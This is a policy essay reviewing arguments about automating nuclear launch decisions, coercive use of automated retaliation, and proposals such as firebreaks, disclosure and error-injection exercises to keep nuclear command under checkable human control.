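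Finally, the system must prevent more nuclear wars than it causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year there is a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack intended to destroy the US leadership, and that automatic retaliation would deter half of these attacks. It would then prevent one war every 20,000 years on average, so it would have to launch by mistake less often than that. By the earlier rule for testing rare events, engineers would need about 60,000 years without a mistaken launch to be 95 percent confident that the system met this standard. Simulations would take less time but would cover only the attacks and faults that someone had thought of.

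This last premise is the weakest. Lowther and McGiffin are right that short warning times are dangerous, but the remedies that keep a person in charge do not require anyone to prove such a low error rate.

Some writers doubt that any leader would accept automatic launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to hand over important decisions. Their reluctance is reassuring in peacetime, but a ruler who expects to be killed may care more about retaliation than control. Soviet officials considered a fully automatic system before they chose Perimeter.

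New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* takes a middle position. It suggests that AI could help a president compare the damage from different options more carefully than is possible today in a few minutes. The president would still make the decision, but would rely more on information that nobody in the conference had time to check.

### Automation as a way to make threats

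A government could also automate nuclear use to coerce an opponent. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) imagine that Russia invades Estonia or Poland and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes.

Their argument starts from the weakness of ordinary nuclear threats. If Russia attacked a NATO country with nuclear weapons, it could expect nuclear retaliation, so NATO leaders have reason to think Russia is bluffing. The norm against nuclear use makes the threat even less believable. But NATO leaders might give in to a threat they don't fully believe. If they thought a nuclear attack would be 1,000 times as bad as abandoning Estonia, they would have reason to back down once they put the chance of an attack above one in 1,000.

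The next premise is that automation makes the threat more credible, because the attack no longer depends on a leader's willingness to order it. This is true only if the leader cannot easily switch the system off. NATO can expect Russia's leaders to use an off switch, if they have one, before they bring about their own destruction. Without one, Russia could not stop an attack set off by a sensor fault or by a border incident that the software misclassified as an intervention.

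Russia would also have to convince NATO that the system was real. It could announce and demonstrate the system, but that would not prove that officers had no hidden way to intervene. Letting foreign inspectors examine the software might prove more, but it could also show them how to disable the system.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested reactions to an automated threat in a survey experiment with members of the British parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. This is good evidence that automation can affect judgement, and the sample usefully included politicians. But respondents did not have to work out whether Russia was lying about the automation, as a real government would, and they did not face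 pressure from allies or the consequences of giving in.

The experiment also measured how the targets of a threat might respond, but not whether Russian leaders would risk making one. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that states may be tempted to build such systems, which they call incredibly dangerous. A government has a reason to make the threat if its opponents would back down, but it would share the danger of an accidental war. NATO could also automate its response, leaving neither side time to back down.

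### Making human control checkable

According to the Arms Control Association, the nuclear-armed states had not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations as of July 2026, and the major ones were not discussing how to put human control into practice. *AI and Nuclear Command* (Arms Control Today, November 2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

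Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, has proposed several "firebreaks" that would stop a command system from taking any step toward nuclear use without human approval. For example, AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. Engineers can check for a physical connection more easily than they can predict everything a large program might do. But a person could still order a launch because of a false warning.

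He would also ban AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets, both in prepared plans and during a war. The ban would keep AI out of work where its mistakes could kill many people, but its scope would be hard to define. Planners already use ordinary software to assign weapons, and an inspector would need a rule for deciding when an improved version counted as AI.

Other proposals rely on disclosure. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that implement human control of AI in their command systems. Kimball proposes that they regularly tell an international group of experts what AI they use and what precautions they take. Such reports would let other governments compare promises and ask questions, but a state could leave out its most sensitive programs.

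An article in War on the Rocks calls for a numerical limit on the probability of an accidental launch. The United States already has such a limit for warheads, a one-in-a-billion chance of premature explosion. Engineers can test a warhead's electrical locks separately and combine the results. They would find it much harder to calculate the chance that a misleading summary, a tired officer and a political crisis would together produce a mistaken order.

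A government could at least measure parts of that chain by planting errors in the displays used for exercises and counting how many the officers caught. If they caught all 50, the government could be 95 percent confident that they would miss fewer than about 6 percent of similar errors. Publishing the results would give other countries some evidence that human control meant more than pressing a button, though details of the missed errors could help an enemy plan a deception.

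Verification between rivals is harder. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not software, which a government could change soon after an inspection. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, still gives two reasons for hope about agreements on AI. Because much AI comes from private companies, some AI standards and tests are already public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement without revealing secret programs. The paper also argues that militaries adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to remain useful for years. But two countries could adopt the same test without either being able to confirm that the other had applied it to its real command system.

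Shanahan (2026), a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries less about AI with launch authority than about AI that changes what commanders believe and speeds up their decisions. In *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, he considers this potentially the most serious risk. Even a verified ban on automatic launch would not address it. Much of AI's influence on commanders could come from conventional military systems, which an agreement limited to nuclear command would not cover.
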